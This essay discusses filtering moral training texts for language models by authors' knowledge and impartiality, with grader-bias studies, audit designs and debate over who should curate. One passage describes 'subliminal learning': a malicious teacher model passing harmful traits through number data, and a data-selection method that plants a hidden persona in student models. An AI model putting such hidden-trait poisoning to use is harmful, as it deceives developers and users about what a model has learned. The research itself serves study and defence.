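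One objection is that curators may have chosen knowledge and impartiality because these qualities lead to answers they like. Jonathan Harrison raised that suspicion against Firth in 1971, in a passage that Campbell quotes. If the ideal observer turned out to disapprove of something we approve of, Harrison wrote, we would redefine the observer until it agreed with us, which amounts to "rigging the election". Richard Henson had come close to recommending this in 1956. He noticed that nothing in Firth's list guarantees that the observer would prefer people to be happy, and thought we would surely have to build the observer to take a stand on happiness.

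Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, turned the suspicion into a general argument, which a watch can illustrate. It makes sense to charge a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows, and a charged watch tracks it better. If the watch's reading determined the time, a flat battery would not be a fault. Likewise, if an ideal judge's reaction is what makes an act right, there is no independent truth that knowledge and calm could help the judge track. The theorist then needs another reason to prefer an informed judge to an ignorant one. The obvious one is that informed judges give the answers the theorist already accepts, but Enoch considers this too ad hoc to justify the choice.

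Sobel's (2009) reply, *Subjectivism and Idealization*, concerns a person's own good, not morality. Sobel argues that someone who wants a thing under a false description does not, in a sense, want it as it really is. Information corrects this without any prior view about what the person ought to want. Sobel compares the process to finding out which ice cream someone likes best. Testers cleanse the palate between flavours and vary the order, and they can work double-blind so that their hopes don't affect the result. Enoch rejected this argument in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

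Sobel's reply works well for the knowledge condition. The forum author who thinks kidneys grow back is judging a practice that does not exist, and a curator can discount the comment for that reason alone. But a furious author with the right facts is judging the real practice, as is a broker, so the conditions of calm and impartiality need another defence.

Ben-Moshe finds support for impartiality in everyday life. A child enjoys a mother's praise for a drawing, then finds it less satisfying after learning that she mistook a brother's drawing for the child's. Later the child discounts even her well-informed praise, because she is partial to her own child, and looks for a less attached judge. People correct for ignorance and partiality in this way long before they have a moral theory to defend. Ben-Moshe admits that the argument relies on a prior commitment to impartiality, but thinks nearly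 everyone shares it.

Calm has the weakest support. Ben-Moshe's spectator needs knowledge, impartiality and sympathy, and Rawls asks judges to know their emotional leanings and allow for them, which an angry author can do. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines a related view, that what a person should value depends on what an idealized version of that person would value. He asks why calm judgments should count for more than heated ones. He thinks full information is the easiest condition to justify, because someone who has it is missing nothing that the world could supply, but he suspects that the other conditions already include value judgments. The sample rubric already accommodates the doubt about calm, because it gives credit for answering objections and doesn't score tone.

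Carlsmith also argues that we can't rely on idealized judges to confirm that the conditions used to idealize them were the right ones. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods and turns most of its readers into egoists. Afterwards the readers will say that it opened their eyes, but they would say the same if it had brainwashed them. Similarly, if a model is trained on measured, scholarly essays, its answers might support a filter that selects such essays, but this would be very weak evidence that the filter is a good one.

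How much of this harms a source filter depends on whether the curator thinks an ideal judge's reaction is evidence of what is right or is what makes acts right. If it is only evidence, Enoch's argument does not apply, because the curator is trying to track an independent fact more accurately, though with no separate way to check the result. If the reaction makes acts right, the curator needs Sobel's or Ben-Moshe's defence, or can present the filter as a proposal to revise our idea of rightness. Enoch concedes that revisionary theories are in a better position.

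Campbell takes the revisionary route and distinguishes between a harmless and a harmful use of prior moral beliefs. We need some moral beliefs to know that morality is about such things as welfare and justice, and that an ideal observer who cared only about the number of blades of grass in Mongolia would therefore be useless. But an observer built to share every reaction we already have would be useless too. The corresponding rule for curators is to test conditions against verdicts that nobody disputes, such as the wrongness of torture for fun, and never against the question that the filter is meant to inform. However, a verdict that nobody disputes at a given time may be an error that everyone shares.

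### Interpreting the conditions

Agreement on impartiality can hide disagreement about who must be treated impartially. Rawls's competent judge must sympathize with "human interests", while Campbell's observer cares about the welfare of all conscious creatures. Ben-Moshe's fully developed spectator considers all people affected by an act, but Ben-Moshe leaves the starting point open, because even a slaveholder believes in impartiality among slaveholders. Each of these philosophers would decide whether future people or animals count when defining the judge, observer or spectator, before any text about meat came up.

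The choice of whose interests count has a large effect on which texts pass. Suppose a curator has 100 texts on whether eating meat is wrong, 50 defending it and 50 criticizing it. All of them describe what the meat trade does to farmers, slaughterhouse workers and consumers, and hold these groups to the same standard, so all would pass if only living people counted. Under the sample rubric, a text that ignores an affected group loses both points for impartiality and fails. If animals also counted, 15 defences and 40 criticisms would pass, because they consider what farming is like for the animals. If future people counted but animals didn't, 10 defences and 20 criticisms would pass, because they consider what farming does to the climate those people will live in. If all three groups counted, 5 defences and 18 criticisms would pass.

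| Who counts as affected | Defences that pass | Criticisms that pass | Criticisms as a share of passing texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living people | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Living people and animals | 15 | 40 | 73% |
| Living and future people | 10 | 20 | 67% |
| All of these | 5 | 18 | 78% |

These invented numbers illustrate a real mechanism. No grader looked at a conclusion, yet the wider definitions turned an even split into a large majority. A curator who thinks eating meat is wrong probably thinks so because animals count morally, and so will find the second row natural.

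Counting only living people is not neutral either. It lets 35 defences of meat-eating pass as impartial although they never mention an animal. To a critic of meat-eating, they look like defences of slavery that consider only the owners. The definition of who counts also changes which facts are relevant. An author who defends eating meat but admits that caged hens suffer would earn a point for including a fact against their own conclusion, unless the curator had ruled that a hen's suffering is no reason against anything.

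"Interested party" can be defined just as broadly or narrowly. If only money creates a stake, the filter marks down cattle farmers and the paid staff of animal charities. If pleasure and habit also count, nearly everyone who eats meat has a stake in defending it, and the filter would remove most defences. A curator could reply that vegetarians have a stake too, because they have organized their lives and friendships around a belief. Almost nobody could then write an impartial text. Animals cannot write, so there is no direct remedy for the problem of excluded testimony here either.

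The rubric could avoid fixing the circle in advance by awarding the impartiality point to any text that states whose interests it counts and answers the best argument for a different circle. A defender of eating meat could then pass by arguing that animals matter less than people, and a critic by arguing that they don't. Both sides could accept this criterion, and it is verdict-independent in the relevant sense. But a polished argument for leaving enslaved people out of the circle would also pass. To exclude it, the curators would have to assert that enslaved people count, which is a moral verdict, though one that almost everybody now shares. Premise 3 is therefore true of interpretation, at least for disputes about who counts. In the dispute over kidney sales, both sides agree that sellers, patients and donors all matter, so the curators have much less room to steer the result.

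### Applying the conditions to texts

Even with settled definitions, graders may judge a text better informed because they agree with it. In 2011 Dan Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman reported an experiment in which Americans judged whether a scientist with strong academic credentials was an expert. When the scientist described climate change as an established risk, people with individualistic values, who tend to value commerce and industry highly, were over 70 percentage points less likely to call him an expert than people with egalitarian values. The pattern reversed when the same scientist called the evidence unsettled.

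The broader theory behind the experiment predicts that telling the public about a scientific consensus will divide people further, since each side attends to the evidence that suits it. *Gateway Illusion or Cultural Cognition Confusion?* (van der Linden and colleagues, 2017) argues that this prediction has largely failed, though Kahan had attacked these researchers' own work. Their criticism concerns how people's opinions change after they hear a message. It leaves open whether people recognize expertise selectively, which is what matters to a curator.

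The people in the experiment could have been rational. A grader who is 90 percent sure that kidney sales are wrong might believe that good authors reach the right answer 80 percent of the time and poor ones 50 percent of the time, and that half of all authors are good. The chance that a good author opposes sales is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74 percent, compared with 50 percent for a poor author. By Bayes' rule, the grader should think an author who opposes sales is good with probability 0.74 / (0.74 + 0.50), about 60 percent, and an author who supports sales is good with probability 0.26 / (0.26 + 0.50), about 34 percent. The grader has reasoned consistently and still favors authors who share the grader's view. Honest graders can therefore make premise 4 true, and telling them to be fair may not prevent this.

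A language model that grades texts could also filter them by its own moral opinions. *BiasScope* (2026) defines a "fallacy-oversight bias", in which a model grader focuses on whether the final conclusion is correct and overlooks equivocation or circular reasoning in the argument. On a disputed moral question, a grader can judge correctness only by its own opinions, so this bias would lead it to select texts for their conclusions rather than for the quality of their sources.

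Results from recent tests are mixed, and none of the tests measures quite what a moral curator needs. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025), a model wrote arguments of up to 100 words for each side of questions that have no agreed answer, and another copy of the same model graded them. The researchers then replaced the arguments with bare answers such as "Yes" or "Disagree". The graders gave these very low scores, so reaching a conclusion the grader favoured was not enough to earn a high score. The graders may still have been more lenient towards arguments for conclusions they favoured, and the test with bare answers can't show whether they were.

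One result is some evidence against model graders strongly preferring arguments they agree with. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) had four models argue for and against positions on which they had prior beliefs, and had another model compare the arguments. The grader tended to rate arguments that contradicted the debaters' beliefs as clearer, more relevant and better supported (p < 0.0001 for each). The evidence is limited because the grader may not have shared the debaters' beliefs, though language models often have similar opinions.

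Research on politics shows how hard it is to find a neutral grader. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used three models as graders because their political leanings differ: Grok-4.1, the furthest right of the models tested, GPT-4.1-mini, the furthest left, and Claude-3.7-Sonnet, near the centre. The graders agreed closely, with agreement between 0.84 and 0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. On average, they gave a clearly left-leaning control text +50.1 and a clearly right-leaning one −62.3. They gave a text written to be balanced +15.5, and their scores for it hardly differed.

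Perhaps the balanced text did lean left, or perhaps all three graders misplaced the centre, in which case choosing graders with different leanings did not remove a bias they shared. Simple agreement bias would not explain the score, since we would expect a left-leaning grader to rate a centrist text as right-leaning. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) used graders from China, the European Union and the United States, on the grounds that a model's leanings cannot be separated from the labels it assigns. The graders agreed least about the war between Russia and Ukraine, where the Chinese model, DeepSeek, differed most from the others. Here, using varied graders did expose a disagreement that a single grader would have hidden.

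The best evidence on moral arguments is still the comparison by Chiu and colleagues, in which 30 pairs of expert arguments for opposite conclusions got nearly equal scores. Together, the tests suggest that a model with a detailed rubric need not favour its own side much, but they don't rule out that it will on a question where it has a firm opinion.

### Less partisan than choosing verdicts

A defender of the filter can grant that its criteria rest on moral judgments but deny that it selects sources by their verdicts, because such judgments need not favour one side of a particular dispute. People on both sides of the debate over kidney sales, for example, accept that a poor seller's pain matters as much as a rich patient's. Similarly, the rule that a judge must hear both parties expresses a moral view about fairness but does not determine who should win.

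The difference in degree can also be large. Suppose that 1,000 texts support kidney sales and 1,000 oppose them. A slightly biased source filter might keep 620 of the supporting texts and 480 of the opposing ones, a split of about 56 to 44. A verdict filter in favour of sales would keep all the supporting texts, good and bad, and none of the opposing ones. Unlike the verdict filter, the source filter removes 380 poor arguments for the curators' view and leaves the model 480 careful arguments against it.

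This reply works when both sides share the values in the criteria. It fails when they disagree about those values, as with animals and meat-eating, because a criterion that includes a disputed value favors one side. The reply also overlooks that everyone can see what a verdict filter does. A developer who trained only on texts against kidney sales would have to defend that choice in public. A developer whose source filter produced a 73 percent majority against eating meat could present the result as the opinion of the best-informed and most impartial authors, and critics would have to study the rubric to find out how the majority arose. At a low sampling temperature, even a 56 percent majority could become the model's verdict every time.

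As a quick check, a curator can list the texts that the filter passed but the curator disagrees with, and the texts that it rejected but the curator agrees with. If both lists are short, the filter is probably selecting texts that match the curator's verdicts, whatever its stated criteria are.

### Audits

Better checks are meant to separate a text's quality from its conclusion. The simplest in principle is to fix the criteria before anyone knows which texts will pass. This is similar to Sobel's double-blind tasting, and it rules out the repeated redefinition that Harrison described. It is useful because scores depend heavily on a rubric's wording, as Zhu and Lazar found. The curators can revise a draft rubric on practice topics, such as tipping or school uniforms, then publish it and make no further changes.

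Curators who commit to a rubric in advance can still choose one that favours their own views. Sobel doubts that philosophers idealize in order to reach the answers they want, because it is hard to know what a fully informed person would want. The effects of a source filter are far easier to predict. Anyone can guess that requiring impartiality toward animals will favour critics of meat-eating, and can confirm the guess on a small sample in an afternoon. The published rubric should therefore come with a forecast of its effect on each side, or with results for several definitions, as in the table above.

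As another check, the curator can mask each essay's conclusion before scoring. Deleting the last paragraph is rarely enough, because an essay's title and choice of examples usually reveal its conclusion. To test the masking, the curator can have another grader guess the hidden conclusion. If the guesses are usually right, the masking has failed. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) contains a suitable prompt, which asks a model which of two options a narrative supports and lets it answer that the narrative is neutral or gives too little information. The same paper warns that noisy text makes measurements of a grader's bias fragile, so the curator should also check that masking has not left one side's essays full of broken sentences.

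Graders can't apply some criteria when the conclusion is masked. The sample rubric gives a point for a fact that counts against the text's conclusion, and a grader who doesn't know the conclusion can't award that point. The curator could instead ask for at least one relevant fact on each side.

*Poli-Bias* (2026) combined several such precautions in a study of how models treat countries in international conflicts. The grader, Claude Opus 4.5, compared pairs of responses on five kinds of bias, quoted both responses to support each score, and named the country that any inconsistency favoured. It graded no other Anthropic models. Masking the countries' identities changed the scores only slightly, and repeating the scoring with GLM-4.7, a model from a different family, led to the same main conclusions. A curator of moral data could use the same design, although an argument's conclusion is harder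 to mask than a country's name.

Matched texts give a more direct measurement. A writer uses one set of facts and objections to write two essays of similar length and care that reach opposite conclusions. The verdict effect is the pass rate for essays on one side minus the pass rate for those on the other. If 62 percent of the essays for kidney sales pass and 48 percent of those against them do, the verdict effect is 14 points. With 500 essays on each side, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 8 to 20 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With 50 on each side, it runs from about −5 to 33 points, which is too wide to show which side the filter favors, if either.

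The same gap in ordinary web texts would be harder to interpret. Supporters of sales might be better informed on average, perhaps because more of them are doctors, and an unbiased filter would then pass more of their texts. Equal pass rates would not prove that the filter is fair, since a bias towards the weaker side could cancel out a real difference in quality. Even matched essays may differ if the writer argued one side with more conviction.

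Masking the conclusions can narrow down the cause. Suppose the web texts also show the 14-point gap, but the pass rates are 57 and 52 percent when graders score the same texts with the conclusions hidden. The gap is then 5 points, so about 9 of the 14 points came from seeing the conclusions. The other 5 could come from better texts on one side, clues that reveal the hidden conclusions, or a slant in the criteria.

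Opposed teams can separate these possibilities a little further. One team supports kidney sales, the other opposes them, and both apply the same rubric to the same unmasked texts. Say that the supporters pass 62 percent of the texts in favour and 48 percent of those against, a gap of 14 points, while the opponents pass 52 and 54 percent, a gap of −2. If each team leans equally far towards its own side, the supporters' gap is *q* + *b* and the opponents' gap is *q* − *b*, where *b* is the effect of agreement and *q* is whatever both teams see in the texts. Then

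*q* = (14 − 2) / 2 = 6 and *b* = (14 + 2) / 2 = 8.

Each team gives its own side an extra 8 points through agreement, and averaging the two teams' decisions cancels this effect. The remaining 6 points are an advantage that both teams give to texts supporting sales. Those texts may be better, or the rubric may contain a slant that neither team notices. In *PoliticsBench*, for example, the three graders agreed on an off-centre score for a balanced text.

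The teams can detect such a slant only if they disagree about the rubric's assumptions as well as the verdict. For kidney sales, the curator could recruit one team that thinks consent matters most morally and another that thinks exploitation does. For meat-eating, one team would have to reject the rubric's answer to whether animals count, and it might well refuse to score anything by a standard it considers wrong.

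## Who should apply the filter?

An audit by opposed teams works only if someone recruits the teams and acts on what they find. Someone also has to write the rubric, grade the texts and hear complaints from authors whose texts failed. The group best placed to write the rubric may not be the best one to apply or overrule it.

### Who decides now

Developers currently do most of the filtering themselves. Their staff write the rubric and a language model usually grades the texts, as in the FineWeb-Edu pipeline. No developer has described how it would choose curators for moral texts, but Anthropic has documented how it wrote Claude's constitution, which involved a related decision.

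Anthropic's constitution guides Claude's training, but it is not a source filter, because nobody uses it to sort human authors by their knowledge or impartiality. *Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) calls it a crucial part of the training process, and *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company uses it to produce synthetic data and rank responses. Joe Carlsmith, the philosopher with doubts about idealized judges, helped write it. In a talk at Yale Law School, Carlsmith (2026) said that such documents matter more for creating and grading training data than for instructing the model directly. This kind of grading is closer to a verdict filter, because a response can score badly for what it concludes.

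The acknowledgements to Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* name Amanda Askell, who leads the company's work on Claude's character, as the primary author. They also list 17 outside commenters, including legal scholars, AI researchers, the philosopher Will MacAskill and two Catholic clergymen. Several Claude models commented on drafts and often supplied first-draft text. Anthropic consulted more widely after publication, and its *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) reports dialogues with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups.

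W Magazine asked Askell how to decide who gets a say in Claude's values. Askell hoped to include as wide a range of people as possible, starting with the major religious groups and political perspectives in the United States and then extending to other countries. Someone had pointed out, for example, that Claude tends not to mention religion when it discusses grief, although many religious people would find that helpful. Askell was sure that Anthropic was still missing things.

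Some critics think the constitution simply reproduces its authors' outlook. *AI’s Moral Compass*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review, finds its values "strikingly similar to those of its creators", whom it describes as mostly agnostics and atheists with liberal assumptions. One of its examples of liberal bias, the hope that economic growth could lift billions out of poverty, is weak because many conservatives share that hope. A better example is that the constitution lists the welfare of animals and "all sentient beings" among the values Claude should weigh, along with the wellbeing and equal treatment of individuals. Whether animals count is a moral choice, and it can decide which texts about meat pass a filter. Anthropic concedes in the constitution that its aims are "not fully neutral" between ethical positions. The opinion piece favors basing Claude's ethics on the Catechism of the Catholic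 Church instead, which is no more neutral.

Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, objects that publishing Claude's constitution tells people what Anthropic intends but doesn't make the company answerable to the people in dozens of countries whom Claude affects. This objection would apply even if the constitution's writers had an excellent outlook. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, notes that Anthropic doesn't say who must approve changes to it. He would like Anthropic to commit to consulting at least Askell and the latest Claude Opus model, and to publicly announcing any decision to override one of them.

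### Developers, philosophers and religious traditions

Unlike the other candidates, developers can train a model on the filtered texts and see what changes. They can also test outside advice in experiments. After a discussion with scholars about how mentors help people to act well, Anthropic gave Claude a tool that returned a short reminder of its ethical commitments during a task. Misaligned behaviour fell markedly on several internal tests, but the researchers don't yet know how much of the effect came from the reminder and how much from the pause.

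But a developer would fail its own impartiality test, because it sells the model and has a stake in what the model says about copyright, advertising or the regulation of AI. Anthropic asks Claude to weigh harm to the company's reputation and finances, but not to favour the company in other ways. Governments may also object to a developer's choices. Business Report (2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research under secretary, complaining of a company's "policy preference that is baked into the model through its constitution". But a government department that applied the filter would be an interested party too.

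Moral philosophers know how to judge an argument's quality separately from its conclusion, as the specialists who wrote the MoReBench criteria showed. Oisín Keohane, a philosopher at the University of Dundee, told The Irish Times that when philosophers refuse to work with AI companies, the companies' moral choices become "less examined" rather than better. Keohane also said that philosophy cannot make anyone ethical, and the experiments on order and wording give little reason to trust philosophers' snap judgments more than other people's. Philosophers may also prefer texts that resemble their own. Their training suits them better to writing and criticizing a rubric than to making the final decision on which texts pass.

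Philosophers who work for a developer also depend on it for their jobs. The same article reports that Chloé Bakalar, OpenAI's head of ethics and a co-author of *Positive Alignment*, left and that the company has not replaced her. OpenAI replied that ethical considerations are deeply embedded in its work.

Religious and cultural traditions contain centuries of thought about grief, debt, forgiveness and how people acquire good character, and they represent far more people than philosophy departments do. Brian Patrick Green, a Catholic who teaches AI ethics at Santa Clara University and commented on the constitution, told Scientific American that Anthropic seems to realize its power is "outstripping their in-house wisdom".

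But traditions hold moral verdicts as well as methods of judging. A curator who scored texts by their faithfulness to scripture would be applying a verdict filter wherever scripture gives a verdict. Traditions also disagree with one another. Cosmos Institute, which funds and teaches people who build AI, points out that the model reconciles their conflicting claims internally before the user sees anything. A Catholic and a Buddhist might each recognize some of their own views in the answer without accepting the compromise. A safer role for traditions would be to nominate their best writing on each side of a question and challenge the filter when it rejects texts they consider wise.

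### The public

A developer can also ask the people the model will affect. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes an experiment in which members of the American public wrote the principles for a version of Claude. A survey company recruited 1,002 adults to represent the population by age, gender, income and geography, but could not balance the sample by race. The researchers excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because a pilot without this screening had produced poor data.

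Participants proposed principles and voted on one another's, submitting 1,127 statements and casting 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant statements, which left 275. An algorithm sorted participants into two opinion groups according to their votes. Each statement's score was the estimated probability that a member of one group would agree with it, multiplied by the same probability for the other group. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that such a process amounts to a kind of majority rule, but this scoring method reduces that risk.

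Suppose two thirds of participants belong to the first group, and 90 percent of them support a principle, compared with 40 percent of the second group. Overall support is 73 percent, but the score is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, below the effective cut-off of 0.723, so the principle fails. A principle that 86 percent of each group supports scores 0.74 and passes. The method doesn't protect groups too small to form their own cluster. If one adult in 5,000 had sold a kidney, the sample would probably include no sellers.

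The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. About half the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's, but the public's emphasized objectivity, impartiality and accessibility more. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested, such as disability. It scored almost the same as the other model in school mathematics (85.6 against 85.2 percent) and general knowledge (72.3 against 72.4 percent). When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence, while the other model declined to answer. Abiri complains that Anthropic showed public input could work and then published its 2026 constitution without mentioning the experiment.

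These participants wrote rules for an assistant rather than criteria for choosing texts, but their interest in impartiality suggests that a public panel might accept the conditions of a source filter. People who agree that a judge should be unbiased could still disagree about whether animals count. The public may also be better at judging sources than at judging issues. Someone who doesn't know how kidney donors fare can still see that a broker has a stake in kidney sales. But a source filter is supposed to correct mistakes that most people make, and a representative panel will share many of them.

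*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes an attempt to find out which values people consider wise, as well as which are popular. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that averaging selects "the fat middle of wisdom". They had GPT-4 interview 500 Americans, a sample representative by age, sex and political affiliation, about how a chatbot should answer a difficult question, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. If a participant replied with a slogan, GPT-4 asked what they had paid attention to when making important choices in their own life. It then summarized each participant's answers as a "values card", which the participant could correct.

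Next, GPT-4 wrote stories in which someone moved from one participant's value to another's, and other participants said whether that person had become wiser. The researchers defined a value as wiser if it clarifies what mattered about the old one or balances it with other important concerns. When a majority saw a gain in wisdom, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values, 100 arrows and only one small cycle. They ranked the values with PageRank, a method developed for web pages, which ranks a value highly if people consider it wiser than other highly ranked values. In a follow-up survey, 89 percent of participants thought their own value had ended up in a fair position.

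The method also seemed to find expertise without anyone choosing experts in advance. In sixty conversations with people who had had an abortion or considered one, the most commonly expressed value was "Informed Autonomy". As the researchers included judgments from more participants, this value rose in the PageRank ordering but fell slightly in a ranking by direct votes alone. A similar process might give weight to what kidney sellers know even if few of them take part.

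But this is only one value on one question, and an opponent of abortion could object that "Informed Autonomy" already favours leaving the decision to the woman. Participants may also have responded partly to GPT-4's storytelling, since it wrote the stories to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They left training a model on the graph to later work.

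A curator could adapt the method by showing people two essays that reach the same conclusion about kidney sales and asking which author understood the issue better. Since the essays agree, people's opinions on kidney sales would have little influence on their choice.

### AI models

A language model is the only candidate that could read all the moral texts on the web. It can apply one rubric to every text, quote its reasons, and grade the texts again with the authors' names or conclusions hidden. It also has no financial stake in the questions being debated, such as whether to allow kidney sales. But a model learns its standards from human text and from a developer's later training, so the people who shaped it would still influence its grades.

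A model can also apply a reasonable criterion in the wrong place. *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, when assessing answers to Urdu questions about gender equality, often failed those that firmly defended women's rights. One question was whether the system would improve if women lost their jobs. The model treated the lack of conservative religious counterarguments as a flaw, as if reasonable people differed on this question. A moral filter that rewards stating opposing arguments could make the same mistake and reject a sound essay against forced marriage for leaving out the case in favour.

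A less visible problem is that models can pass on traits through apparently unrelated data, which Cloud and colleagues named "subliminal learning" in 2025. They instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. After removing anything that was not a number, they trained a second copy of the original model, the student, on the sequences. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent before. When earlier training had made the teacher malicious, students trained on its numbers sometimes gave violent or criminal advice, even though the researchers had also deleted numbers with sinister associations.

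The transfer mostly failed when the teacher and student came from different base models. That suggests the signal lies in statistical patterns specific to a model, not in meaning that a reader could find. Cloud and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, when a teacher and student start with the same parameters, one small step of training the student to imitate the teacher moves the student towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, whatever the imitated output is about.

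In these experiments the teacher wrote the data, whereas a source filter selects texts that people wrote. The result therefore applies most directly to the synthetic moral texts that Laukkonen and colleagues propose. But later work suggests that selection can also pass on hidden traits. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (2026) describes a method for selecting examples from an ordinary dataset of preferred and rejected answers. The method keeps the examples where a hidden instruction, such as one to adopt a certain persona, most increases a model's preference for the preferred answer. Students trained on these examples showed the trait without receiving the instruction, even when they had a different architecture from the model used for selection.

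Those researchers deliberately selected examples to produce a trait, and an honest grader that follows a moral rubric may have no comparable effect. Still, their result means a curator can't rule out the problem by reading the selected texts or by using a grader from a different family than the student.

A grader's traits can also reach the student more simply, through the grader's choice of which texts to pass. Suppose half of the good essays on kidney sales emphasize personal freedom and half emphasize duties to the community, and a grader passes 55 percent of the first kind and 45 percent of the second. The student then reads a 55 to 45 mix. If the student grades the surviving texts with the same slight preference, and its own student does likewise, the essays on freedom will make up 73 percent of the collection after five rounds, though no individual decision would look unreasonable.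 To detect such effects, a curator could train one small model on the selected texts and another on a random sample with the same split of verdicts, then compare their answers on subjects that the rubric doesn't cover.

### Who chooses the curators?

All the candidates have weaknesses, so a developer might look for curators who are themselves well informed, impartial and reflective. But someone must choose the standard for who qualifies. If only qualified people may choose it, somebody has to identify them first, which again requires a standard, and so on without end. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty in founding a constitution, when no authority yet exists to approve the process for creating one.

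One way to end the regress is to use a fair procedure, such as a lottery for seats on a panel. A lottery doesn't require anyone to decide who is wise, and people who dislike the panel's decision may accept it because they had an equal chance to take part. The question becomes who is entitled to a say instead of who judges well. Someone still has to design the procedure, though. In the experiment on public principles, the researchers supplied 21 opening statements, decided which contributions were irrelevant, and stopped at 95 ideas because Anthropic's constitution contained 95. They published their data so that others could examine these decisions.

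Fairness also differs from accuracy. Any result of a fair coin toss is fair, but a fair trial can still convict an innocent person. A source filter is like the trial, because its advocates claim that the selected authors make better moral judgments, and they could be wrong. A fair panel can give the filter legitimacy, but it can't show that this claim is true.

Another reply is to start with imperfect curators, then alternately revise the filter and the group that runs it. Beltoft and colleagues propose that an AI constitution should mark each provision as settled, contested or deliberately left open. A provision counts as contested only if disagreement survives informed discussion, belongs to a group and not just to individuals, and concerns values instead of facts. The document records the minority's wording beside the majority's, and the same body drafts both, since a rival drafter might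 write the minority's version badly. The record will show if the same group loses every round. A rubric could treat the moral status of animals as contested, while leaving the complication rate for kidney donors to the evidence.

In their computer simulation, the document remained stable even when half of the participating citizens had bad intentions, as long as well-intentioned people held three quarters of the seats on the deciding body. This is encouraging about sabotage, but it leaves open who should fill the seats. People with good intentions can also share errors. Suppose a filter's verdicts are 5 points from the ideal, everyone consulted shares 2 points of that error, and each revision removes half of the rest. The error falls to 3.5, then 2.75, then about 2.4, but never below 2. Reducing it further requires people who don't share the mistake. Curators should therefore keep every rejected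 text so that a later group with different members can score it again.

Another option is to publish several filters and let users choose among the resulting models. Laukkonen and colleagues want many centres of oversight, and want users to be able to select a system that supports their own long-term aims. Carlsmith likewise sees value in a wide variety of published constitutions, which would help people decide which AI to use. No curator would then have to be right for everyone, and comparing the models would show which moral answers depend on the filter. Training a separate model for each filter would be expensive, but labels could let one model serve several filters.

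Letting users choose could also defeat the filter's purpose. A kidney broker may prefer whichever model approves of brokers, so users' choices would bring back the partiality that curators removed from the training texts. Someone must still decide which filters to offer and which to make the default, and many users will never change the default. The person who chooses is often not the one who bears the consequences. For example, a hospital that uses a model for advice on transplants chooses on behalf of patients and donors who may never learn there was a choice.
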